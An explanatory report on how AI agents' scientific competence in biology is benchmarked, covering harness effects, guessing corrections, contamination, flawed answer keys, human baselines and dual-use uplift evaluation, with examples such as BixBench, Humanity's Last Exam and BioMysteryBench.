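# Evaluating AI agents' scientific competence beyond question-and-answer benchmarks

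## What an evaluation of scientific competence consists of

An evaluation of scientific competence tests how well an AI system does scientists' work. Early tests in biology used multiple-choice questions like those in university exams. Researchers have since turned to testing agents, which are language models that can run code, use tools and take many steps towards a goal. They give an agent a dataset, a research problem or a laboratory task, often as part of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.

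Biologists use the resulting scores to decide whether to trust a system with an analysis, while governments and the developer's safety team use them to judge whether it could help someone do harm. How useful a score is for either purpose depends on which ability the test required and on several design decisions that are rarely reported with the score.

### Four abilities

Competence in a laboratory includes at least four abilities. The first is knowing facts, such as that the gut bacterium *E. coli* grows best at about body temperature. The second is carrying out a stated procedure, such as mixing a salt solution to a written recipe and checking its acidity. The third, which is harder, is choosing a method when the data are ambiguous. If one of three control samples looks nothing like the other two, someone has to decide whether a colleague mislabelled a tube, a machine misread the sample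 or the cells really do vary that much, and the later statistics depend on that decision. The fourth is deciding which question is worth asking, such as whether a laboratory with money for one more experiment should repeat its surprising result or follow up a new lead.

AI systems have mostly been trained and tested on facts and procedures. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) observes that developers mainly train "AI scientists" to search the literature and run experiments, which teaches them how to carry out research but not which research to do. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls choosing a problem "categorically different" from solving one, because the choice depends on a mix of theoretical importance, practicality and the field's needs that is hard to specify formally. If that is right, a high score on solving problems is weak evidence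 that an agent can choose them well.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 try to measure the choice directly by comparing agents' answers with what researchers later did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them and compared these with what the same research community published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at identifying where a field was heading than at turning that into the concrete approaches its researchers went on to pursue. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses 80 choices, each between a follow-up that people really wrote and a plausible alternative. Both benchmarks treat what scientists did next as what was worth doing. But funding and fashion also influence what scientists do, so an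 agent with better judgement than its human colleagues would score lower for departing from their choices.

### The parts of an evaluation

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into its elements so that outsiders can inspect each one. For agents in biology, six parts matter most: the task, the harness (the software that supplies a model's tools, files, instructions and limits), the ground truth (the answer used to grade responses, and the evidence for that answer), the grader, the human baseline and the inference someone draws from the score.

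A harmless task shows what each part contributes. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 99 questions about real biological data. In an example from the paper, an agent receives RNA sequencing data, a record of how actively cells use each gene, for two groups of cells and must name the gene that the experimenters disabled in one group. The answer is not always the gene with the largest drop in RNA, since a disabled gene can still produce it.

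**Task.** As it stands, the question requires the agent to choose a method. If it included a list of five candidate genes, the agent would only have to check each one, and a guess would have a one-in-five chance of being right. If it listed the analysis steps in order, the score would reflect how well the agent follows instructions.

A model's **harness** determines whether it can run code and what it can access online. If it can't run code, it has to find patterns in data by reading thousands of numbers. With open internet access, it may find the paper that the data came from. Anthropic let its agents install software and query public databases. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept its agents offline for 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and ran four of its models in both Claude Code and Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash outscored Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude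 Code (an average of 46.97 points against 22.12), but Gemini scored higher in Codex (37.59 against 32.85), so the ranking of these two models depended on the harness.

The effect is smaller on some benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how consistently the same models rank under different harnesses. The consistency coefficient ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.85 on a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published computations.

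Choosing a harness is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Better instructions, more tools and more attempts can raise a score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which elicitation affected performance on certain agent tasks far more than the model version did.

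**Ground truth.** In the disabled-gene example, the answer is a fact about what the experimenters did. If the question were instead which biological process the change affected most, the answer key would probably be a published paper's conclusion, and the score would measure agreement with that conclusion. Answer keys can also contain errors. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports that some questions in BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, had wrong reference answers and others lacked the information needed to reach the expected answer. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, scored 39.5% on the full benchmark and 65.3% on 50 questions that Phylo had checked and, where necessary, repaired. Phylo also removed some questions, so the repairs alone may not account for the whole rise. Phylo makes one of the agents it tested, Biomni Lab, which scored highest on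 both sets. Even with these caveats, the original failure rate of about 60% can't safely be attributed to the agent alone.

**Grader.** A program that checks for the right gene name gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to an agent that did every step sensibly but settled on a closely related gene. A rubric, a list of criteria each worth points, could give that agent credit for checking its controls and using a suitable statistical test, and the score would then measure analytical practice. Zhang and colleagues consider exact matching good for looking up information but poor for whole scientific workflows, for which they prefer a model judge (a language model that grades another model's work).

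Their judge was GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and the same combination took first place, with 57.38 points against 57.31 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. The judge did not know whose work it was grading. But Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same model family as the system under test, because models tend to favour their own output, and removing names does not remove a familiar style. A lead of 0.07 points is too small to be reliable given this possible bias.

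**Human baseline.** Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts and called it human-solvable if at least one of them got it right, a standard well above the average expert's performance. The baseline depends just as much on which people are tested. On fifteen analysis tasks, Phylo recorded 68.5 points for senior scientists from large pharmaceutical companies and 48.5 for junior scientists with about three years of experience. An OpenAI agent running GPT-5.2 scored 51.4, slightly above the junior scientists and well below the senior ones.

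**Inference.** The safest conclusion from the gene task is that a particular model, in a particular harness, names the disabled gene in data like these a certain share of the time. The claim that the model can analyse RNA data goes further, and the claim that it can do biology goes much further. How far these broader claims are justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

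Saturation also limits comparisons between models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are no longer statistically distinguishable and approach the highest level observed. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed saturation. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when all models exceed the human score, because their scores can still differ clearly from one another.

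The index divides the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the expected error in that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the leading models are indistinguishable. On a test of 100 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.91, in the "very high" band. It is this high largely because Akhtar and colleagues make a cautious assumption to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. They use the square root of the number of questions, so 100 questions count as 10. With all 100 counted, the index falls to 0.41. This choice barely affects their ranking of benchmarks, but it often changes the label an individual benchmark receives. With either method, the four-point gap is smaller than its expected error, and many agent benchmarks in biology have about a hundred tasks or fewer.

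### Why biology is hard to test

Software engineers can run a program to see whether it works. In April 2026, Anthropic gave three reasons why biologists can't check their work this way, using metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, as an example. Some patients respond to it and others do not, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to find out why.

The first difficulty in grading scientific work is that a question can have many valid methods. One team might compare the genomes of patients who respond to a treatment with those of patients who don't, while another compares the two groups' gut bacteria. Both approaches are reasonable, and the choice often depends on a team's expertise and equipment. A grader who accepted only one method would mark down good work that used another.

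Subjective choices within a method can also change the conclusion when data are noisy. In 2011 a study reported that a variant near the gene *ATM* predicted the response to metformin. The Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial, then found no such effect, and a later pooled analysis found a real but smaller one. Anthropic attributes the conflict to slight differences in study design, but the pooled analysis, *A gene variant near ATM is significantly associated with metformin treatment response* (van Leeuwen, Nijpels and colleagues, 2012), points to a large difference. The Diabetes Prevention Program followed people who did not yet have diabetes and measured whether metformin delayed the disease, while the other studies followed diabetic patients and recorded whether they reached a blood-sugar target.

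van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore left the trial out. Across 4,443 patients, each copy of the variant multiplied the odds of reaching the target by 1.25, compared with 1.35 in the original report. The finding has since fared worse. *Leveraging large-scale biobank EHRs to enhance pharmacogenetics of cardiometabolic disease medications* notes that a later clinical trial did not confirm it, and that no two genome-wide studies of metformin response have reported the same location in the genome. A benchmark author in 2012 could have used the *ATM* variant as an answer with peer-reviewed support, and would have built a doubtful question.

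Metformin is thus a better example of an unstable answer than of analysts disagreeing over the same data. Stronger evidence of such disagreement comes from ecology. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to answer set questions from two unpublished datasets. One question was whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, yet about a third of the results were statistically significant in one direction or the other. Peer reviewers also rated the methods, but their ratings were not strongly related to how far a result lay from the average, so grading the method may not catch unusual conclusions.

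Agents are susceptible to the same problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents told to hold opposing prior beliefs reported different, often contradictory conclusions from the same data in biology, political science, psychology and public health. A sentence in the harness's instructions can be enough to change the result.

Nobody can yet answer many of the most important questions, which remains a difficulty for Anthropic. According to *Diabetes*, an article on how genes affect drug response, doctors have prescribed metformin for over 60 years, and researchers still debate how it works. An AI system that settled the debate would be valuable, but an examiner has no known answer to check its work against. BioMysteryBench avoids this problem by asking about facts that an experiment determined or a separate test confirmed, so a question can have a sound answer even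 if no human expert can work it out from the data. However, the agent is then recovering something that somebody already knew, which is a different achievement from discovery, although skill at it probably helps with discovery.

### One capability, two kinds of evidence

Dual use means that something can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. An agent that can work out why an experiment failed is useful to a student whose cell cultures keep dying, but it could also help someone with dangerous aims. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments as dual-use capabilities. It adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier to misuse, though not an absolute one.

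A claim that an agent is useful for research requires evidence about whether its results are right, how often they are right on a second attempt, and whether a scientist could spot the errors. A claim about misuse requires evidence that someone could do something with the system that they could not have done without it, despite safeguards and practical obstacles outside the computer.

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that safety researchers use the word for gains that may create risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any gain. A reported uplift therefore means little unless the reader knows who the participants were, what they were trying to do and what help the comparison group had.

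Direct evidence on harmful work is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a study of AI help with weapons development could itself break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers who run uplift trials often substitute harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, so they must also infer whether the results carry over.

The two purposes also call for different amounts of elicitation. A biologist choosing a tool mostly cares how it performs in ordinary use, and a poor harness at worst leads them to overlook a useful one. An assessor of misuse needs to know the most that a determined person could get the model to do, so a low score is reassuring only after a serious attempt to raise it. Even then, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

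The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. The report still describes substantial uncertainty about the effect on actual risk, because a troubleshooting test doesn't include the material obstacles to building a weapon or the person who would have to overcome them.

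## What question-and-answer tests measure and what they miss

In exam-style tests, an AI system gives short answers to questions, and a program checks them against a key. These tests mostly measure the first of the four laboratory abilities, knowing facts, though the harder ones also require several steps of reasoning. The format heavily affects scores even when the tests are used only to measure knowledge, because a list of options gives the test-taker information that nobody has at the laboratory bench.

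### Formats and guessing

In the single-answer form of a multiple-choice question, the test-taker picks one of n options. Someone who knows nothing still picks the right one about once in n tries, so the raw score is a mixture of knowledge and luck. The usual correction assumes that people know the answers to some share c of the questions and guess blindly on the rest. Their score s is then c + (1 − c)/n, and rearranging gives:

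c = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60% on four-option questions becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 47%. The correction matters most for low scores, where 30% becomes about 7%, while 90% becomes about 87%. It also makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare, since 60% on ten-option questions becomes about 56%.

Few people guess blindly, though. A biologist who can rule out two of four options has an even chance of guessing the right answer from the other two, and the formula counts part of that luck as knowledge. Luck also makes low scores noisy. On 100 four-option questions, a blind guesser would get 25 right on average, but any score from about 17 to 33 would be unremarkable.

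Multi-select questions are much harder to guess correctly. The test-taker reads k statements and earns the point only by selecting every true statement and no false one. There are 2^k possible selections, so a blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

This rule can also give low scores to people who know a good deal. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get a four-statement question right 66% of the time and a ten-statement question only 35% of the time.

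### From graduate exams to Humanity's Last Exam

In 2023, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that outsiders could not answer by searching the web, so that the set could be used to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having internet access and more than half an hour per question. Correcting for chance lowers these scores to 53% and 12%, so searching helped the outsiders very little. Leading models passed 90% on GPQA's most carefully checked subset in late 2025, and that subset now does little to distinguish them.

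*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, as a public measure of hazardous knowledge that researchers can also use to test unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Publishing hazardous questions would have defeated the purpose, so its four-option questions cover knowledge that is related to hazardous knowledge or comes before it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

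An early version of the benchmark had 4,157 questions. The version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668, of which 1,273 are about biology. Unlearning research aims to lower a model's score towards 25%, the rate of blind guessing, without changing its scores on general tests.

LAB-Bench (2024) moved closer to everyday research. FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation that builds AI agents for science, designed it to test practical tasks such as finding a fact in a paper, reading a figure, looking up a database entry and spotting a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Its questions were still multiple-choice. Models have since come close to the top score on some parts and overtaken the human baseline on questions about assembling DNA. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports this progress but repeats an earlier warning that the human baseline on those questions has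 weaknesses.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was a response to the saturation of earlier tests. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Several leading models had failed each question before it was accepted. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. The best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%.

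The filter explains some of that failure. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would score up to 4.8% overall, yet GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. All three were used to filter the questions, so the test consisted largely of questions they were known to get wrong. On the questions without images, o3-mini, which was not used as a filter, scored 13.4%, compared with 7.8% for o1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design, and caution against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

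The artificially low start therefore explains part of the later rise, but it can't explain most of it. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Phan and colleagues had said in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not on its own suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

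Each model also had to state how confident it was in its answers. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The 2025 models were often sure of wrong answers, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 percentage points. A scientist who relies on a model needs to know when to doubt it, and an accuracy score doesn't show this.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

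The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology, excludes explicitly hazardous material, and uses multi-select questions. Each virologist received questions from their own areas of expertise and could use the internet. A random set of questions would make a weak human baseline, because a virologist may know one family of viruses well and have never worked with another. Models were compared with each virologist on the same questions.

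The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that o3 outperformed 94% of experts on a virology test. That figure is the share of experts it outscored, not the share of questions it got right. o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while the virologists averaged 22.1%.

Newer models have moved further ahead of experts. The current edition has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models on the other 107, which have four to ten statements each. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions, while the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

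The strict scoring rule widens this gap. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, the experts' score of 21.1% would mean that they judged about 77% of single statements correctly, and the model's 56.4% would mean about 91%. The model is still clearly better, but the experts appear to know much more than their raw score suggests. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors are rarely independent and one misunderstanding can cause several wrong judgments.

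Reflection AI also ran a related 100-question test on human pathogens. All 13 models beat the human reference score of 31%. The top five scored between 60% and 61%, too close to rank them, even though they still got about four in ten questions wrong.

A troubleshooting question includes a written description of what went wrong. In a laboratory, someone has to notice the problem, decide which details matter, and fix it by hand. Reflection AI therefore treats the virology score as a measure of practical knowledge, and says it does not directly assess laboratory execution or how much a model improves its user's results.

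### The same material in different formats

BixBench offers the clearest evidence of how multiple-choice options affect a score. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes 296 questions based on 53 real analyses contributed by specialists. An agent receives the data, runs its own analysis, and then answers in one of three formats: in its own words, from a list that includes "insufficient information", or from a list without that option.

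| System | Open answer | Options, may decline | Options, must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | 9% | 21% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025) | 17% | 25% | 40% |
| BioAgents Deep Research (2026) | 48.8% | 55.1% | 64.4% |

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues built the agent in the last row and report its scores in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which also gives the two earlier models' scores with options. In every row the score rises as the format gives more help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score more than doubled and GPT-4o's more than tripled between the first column and the last, although neither model had become any better at analysing data.

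Luck can account for most of the rise. If each question had four real options, correcting for chance would lower the scores in the last column to about 11%, 20% and 53%, only two to four points above the open-answer scores. Rodriques and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how well the models did with no analysis at all. The 2025 scores in the must-choose format were close to that baseline.

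In the 2026 test, the agent wrote an open answer without seeing the options, and a second model then chose the option that best matched it. The rise in score from 48.8% to 64.4% therefore comes from converting answers into options, not from greater skill in biology. For example, an agent that calculates 41% when the correct answer is 42.5% may be marked wrong in the open format, but if the other options are 10%, 25% and 70%, the second model will choose 42.5%.

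The option to decline lowered the 2026 score by 9.3 points. Declining need not be a fault, since a scientist would usually rather hear "the data can't settle this" than receive a guess, but the benchmark gives no credit for it. The option can also hide ability. When Rodriques and colleagues combined each model's answers from ten runs by vote, the score fell slightly in the format that allowed declining, probably because too many votes went to "insufficient information".

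Weidener and colleagues compare their 64.4% with the earlier models' 40% and 33%, but the procedures differed. In the original procedure, the second model also saw the agent's code and results when choosing an option, so the open-answer scores are safer to compare.

A longer list of options shrinks the effect. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could name suitable software for a biological task. They asked each of 61 questions in both formats and let the agents search the web. The multiple-choice version listed 53 programs, so a blind guess would be right only about 2% of the time, or slightly more often where several programs were acceptable.

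On 32 questions about what a program does, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven scored only marginally lower without it. Every model did worse on 29 questions set in a particular research scenario, though the list generally helped again. Since guessing was almost eliminated, the small remaining difference is probably because recognising a program's name is easier than recalling it.

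Two features of the study complicate the comparison. The open format was more lenient in one respect, because any suitable program counted as correct, even if it was missing from the list. Refusals also counted as failures. Models with private weights often declined the scenario questions, many of which touched on dual-use work, so their low scores partly reflect unwillingness to answer. But the scenario questions were harder even for models that refused almost none of them.

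### What LABBench2 changed

Laurent and colleagues describe LAB-Bench's multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier. Their successor benchmark, LABBench2, uses open answers instead for all its literature questions. Some design tasks have many correct solutions, so LABBench2 includes programs that test whether a proposed design would work, for instance by simulating how a stretch of DNA would be copied.

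LAB-Bench presented a scientific figure as an image with a question about it. LABBench2 has three versions of each such question. The agent receives the figure in the first version, the whole paper in the second, and neither in the third, where it has to find the paper itself. The benchmark's total of 1,912 tasks counts each version separately, and the number of distinct questions is closer to 1,500.

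On the types of task that both benchmarks cover, accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Removing the answer options can't explain all of the drop, because the questions and source material also changed. The three versions of the figure questions isolate one cause, the need to find the relevant information. Models did well when given the figure, worse when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper themselves. Web search helped agents locate papers, but they often still couldn't extract the detail they needed. Questions about specialised databases remained among the hardest.

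A multiple-choice test of figure reading would have missed this weakness entirely, although finding the right document takes up much of a researcher's day.

One new group of tasks tests more than factual knowledge by giving the agent a medical research question and a study that an expert panel excluded from its review, then asking why the panel excluded it. The agent has no checklist, so it must decide which of the study's flaws matters most. This comes closer to testing scientific judgement, but the answer key records one panel's reason, and another panel might have objected to something else. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out laboratory work, ambiguous goals and projects that develop over days or weeks.

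### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or search results. A model can then get a question right by remembering or looking up the answer. Short questions with short answers are especially vulnerable, because a single web page can hold hundreds of them.

To find questions in their exam that could be answered by searching, Phan and colleagues flagged every question that a model answered correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one. They then checked the flagged questions by hand and removed those that were easy to look up. Leading models' scores were about the same before and after the removal, so searchable questions had not inflated the early results much. This finding is less reassuring now, because the audit used small search models from the time. Today's agents search far more persistently, and people have been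 discussing the exam on the web since early 2025.

Training data are harder to audit because few developers publish them. The main defence is to keep some questions secret. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set. A model that scores much higher on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably learned those specific questions. Lee and colleagues have released none of their questions on choosing software. However, outsiders can't check a hidden answer key for mistakes.

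### Answer cues

An answer cue is a feature of multiple-choice options that gives away the correct one. The usual way to check for cues is to show a model the options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could often pick the correct option in this test on popular benchmarks.

The same paper compared grading methods with human graders' verdicts, using the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro and the most carefully checked subset of GPQA. Multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with those verdicts. Agreement was better when the model wrote a free answer and a second model compared it with the answer key, and this method significantly changed the rankings of several models. A biologist who chooses a model by its multiple-choice score may therefore choose the wrong one.

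Models sometimes use real knowledge, not just shortcuts, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might know that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question was about recycling, and pick the can for that reason. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both kinds of reasoning in models that think at length before they answer.

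*BenchMarker* asks three models to answer multiple-choice items from the options alone and then to guess each question. If they choose correctly but guess the wrong question, the item probably contains a cue to the answer that its writer should remove. Another model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one, so the method is better suited to finding suspicious items than to proving that an item is sound.

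### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam has also had the most public dispute over its answers. In July 2025, FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They had earlier estimated the disagreement rate for the whole public set at 15.4%.

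Much of the gap between 30% and 18% is due to differences in procedure. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let question writers respond. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter, which the others had missed. When Phan and colleagues counted a question as disputed after a single objection, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. Some questions also ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will reject such questions.

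Even 18% is a high error rate, and the way the exam was built made errors likely. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The exam also filtered out questions that models answered correctly, which raised the share of errors, because a model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong answer key appears to fail it. If specialists submit 100 questions, 5 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 76 of the 95 sound ones, the filter removes those 76 and keeps 19 sound questions and the 5 bad ones. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21% before any expert looks at the questions.

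Errors in the answer key lower the highest score that correct answers can earn. If all the disputed answers in the key were wrong, a test-taker who was always right would score about 85% on the whole exam, and a model at 74% would be much closer to the ceiling than it appears. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, because it would require giving the same wrong answers as the key. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on this version in October 2026.

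BixBench, also from FutureHouse, had similar problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the questions from the specialists' analyses, and analysts approved, edited or rejected each one, but a later review by Phylo found wrong answers and questions with missing information. Expert review reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them, which is a good reason to publish the rate of disagreement alongside a benchmark's scores.

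### Why such tests are still useful

The strongest practical argument for question-and-answer tests is their low price per answer. They can be expensive to write. WMDP cost more than $200,000, and the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $500,000. But once a test exists, anyone with access can run it again on every new model. Reflection AI put the 107 virology questions to 13 models three times each, and a program could grade all 4,173 answers by exact matching, while a panel of virologists would have needed months.

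Question-and-answer tests are easy to repeat, so they allow comparisons that are rarely practical with more realistic tests. A developer can test a model before and after a change in its training, and faults in the questions will affect both scores in much the same way. The tests are also broad. In the hour an agent might spend on one dataset, it could answer questions from dozens of fields, including some where nobody had thought to look for a weakness.

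Low scores can be more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Low scores are therefore useful to a safety team with many models to assess, because the team can usually skip expensive, detailed tests of models that fail an easy test of the basics.

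A low score shows that a model lacks knowledge only if the model tried to answer correctly and the harness recorded its answers properly. Reflection AI's virology test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses questions it could answer could score badly. *ICCU* uses rules that make a model refuse, so a low WMDP score under this method reflects refusals rather than missing knowledge.

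Small technical faults can have the same effect. The answer format in Reflection AI's harness included a placeholder, beginning with a dollar sign, for models to replace with their choice. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the grading program treated these clear choices as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it. Anyone inclined to find a low score reassuring should first read a sample of the wrong answers.

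## Real datasets with answers that can be checked

Grading an agent's analysis of a real experiment requires an answer that doesn't depend on how someone else analysed it. The answers in BixBench came from individual specialists, whose analytical choices may have shaped them. BioMysteryBench instead uses questions about facts the experimenters already knew, such as which gene they had disabled. These facts don't depend on the choice of statistical method.

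### Hiding a known fact

Specialists from several branches of bioinformatics wrote the questions. Each started with a real dataset, usually raw or lightly processed DNA or RNA sequencing data, and picked a fact about it to serve as the answer. Either the experimenters had controlled that fact or a separate test had established it. For example, the answer to a question about which virus infected a patient is the virus that a PCR test found. Other questions involve picking out a person's mother and father from a set of genomes, or telling the files of a real experiment from those of its controls.

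The author then removes the labels that would reveal the answer, and the agent gets the data, the question and some common analysis software. Only the final answer counts, so an agent can get full marks with a method that the author didn't think of.

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an outside run of the benchmark by a firm that tests AI models, describes a question with twelve samples. The experimenters turned down one gene in four samples and a second gene in another four, and left the last four as controls. The question states which samples belong to which group, and the agent has to name the two genes.

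Sequencing turns each sample into a very large number of short RNA fragments. The agent first works out which gene each fragment came from and counts the fragments per gene. It then looks for a gene whose count is low in the first four samples but not in the other eight, and repeats the search for the second group. Turning down one gene often changes the activity of others, so several genes may fit, and the agent has to work out which one was turned down directly.

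Claude Opus 5 got this question right. It inspected the raw files, adapted the job to the machine's four processor cores, counted the fragments, chose two genes and checked them against the raw data. Muse Spark based its answer on a weak signal and named the wrong genes, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time. Bioinformaticians also need to be able to plan a long computation, but a model that fails at this may still understand the biology.

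Anthropic also required each author to submit a notebook, a document that combines code with its results, to prove that the data contain a signal pointing to the answer. The author already knows the answer, so this task is much easier than the agent's. Suppose a notebook shows that the right gene dropped by an amount that chance would produce one time in a hundred. That is fair evidence for a single gene chosen in advance, but an agent that searches 20,000 genes would find about 200 with equally convincing drops by chance. Nobody could pick out the right gene from among them, even though its signal is in the data. Anthropic accepts that the notebooks do not guarantee that anyone can solve a question from scratch.

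OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* objects to benchmarks built on messy historical datasets because there may be no single correct way to analyze them, and two agents can make different but defensible choices. This matters less when the answer is a recorded fact, but recorded facts answer only a narrow range of questions, nearly all about what a sample is or what somebody did to it. They don't include what the data mean, which is what a working biologist usually wants to know.

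### Solved by at least one of five

Anthropic had up to five experts try each question. Between them, they solved 76, which form the "human-solvable" set. Anthropic removed four of the remaining 27 as faulty and called the other 23 "human-difficult".

At least one expert solved 76 of the 99 questions, or 77%, but this combined result is a poor measure of how well any one of them did. If every expert had a 25% chance on every question, a panel of five would solve 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the questions. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the average expert may have done much better than 25%. With five experts per question, the published counts are consistent with any average from 15% (if only one expert solved each of the 76 questions) to 77% (if all five did). Anthropic's article gives no average, so its claim that current models perform on par with human experts is hard to check.

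### Scores by model generation

Scores on the harder set rose quickly during 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* gives the values from Anthropic's April charts for its weakest and strongest models, Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 added newer models in June. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 used a revised benchmark. Anthropic had removed three human-solvable and six human-difficult questions after outside feedback, leaving 73 and 17. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the revised questions but let the agents reach only a short list of websites and install software only from an internal collection.

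Each cell in the table gives the score on the human-solvable set, followed by the score on the human-difficult set.

| Model | Original 99 questions | Revised 90 questions | Revised, limited internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% / 5.2% | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.4% / 23.5% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 82.6% / 29.6% | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 80.4% / 40.0% | 88.5% / 42.4% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 83.9% / 46.1% | 89.0% / 46.5% | 90.1% / 44.7% |
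| Opus 5 | – | 90.1% / 49.4% | 91.4% / 51.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3% / 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 86.1% / 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 83.6% / 32.9% |

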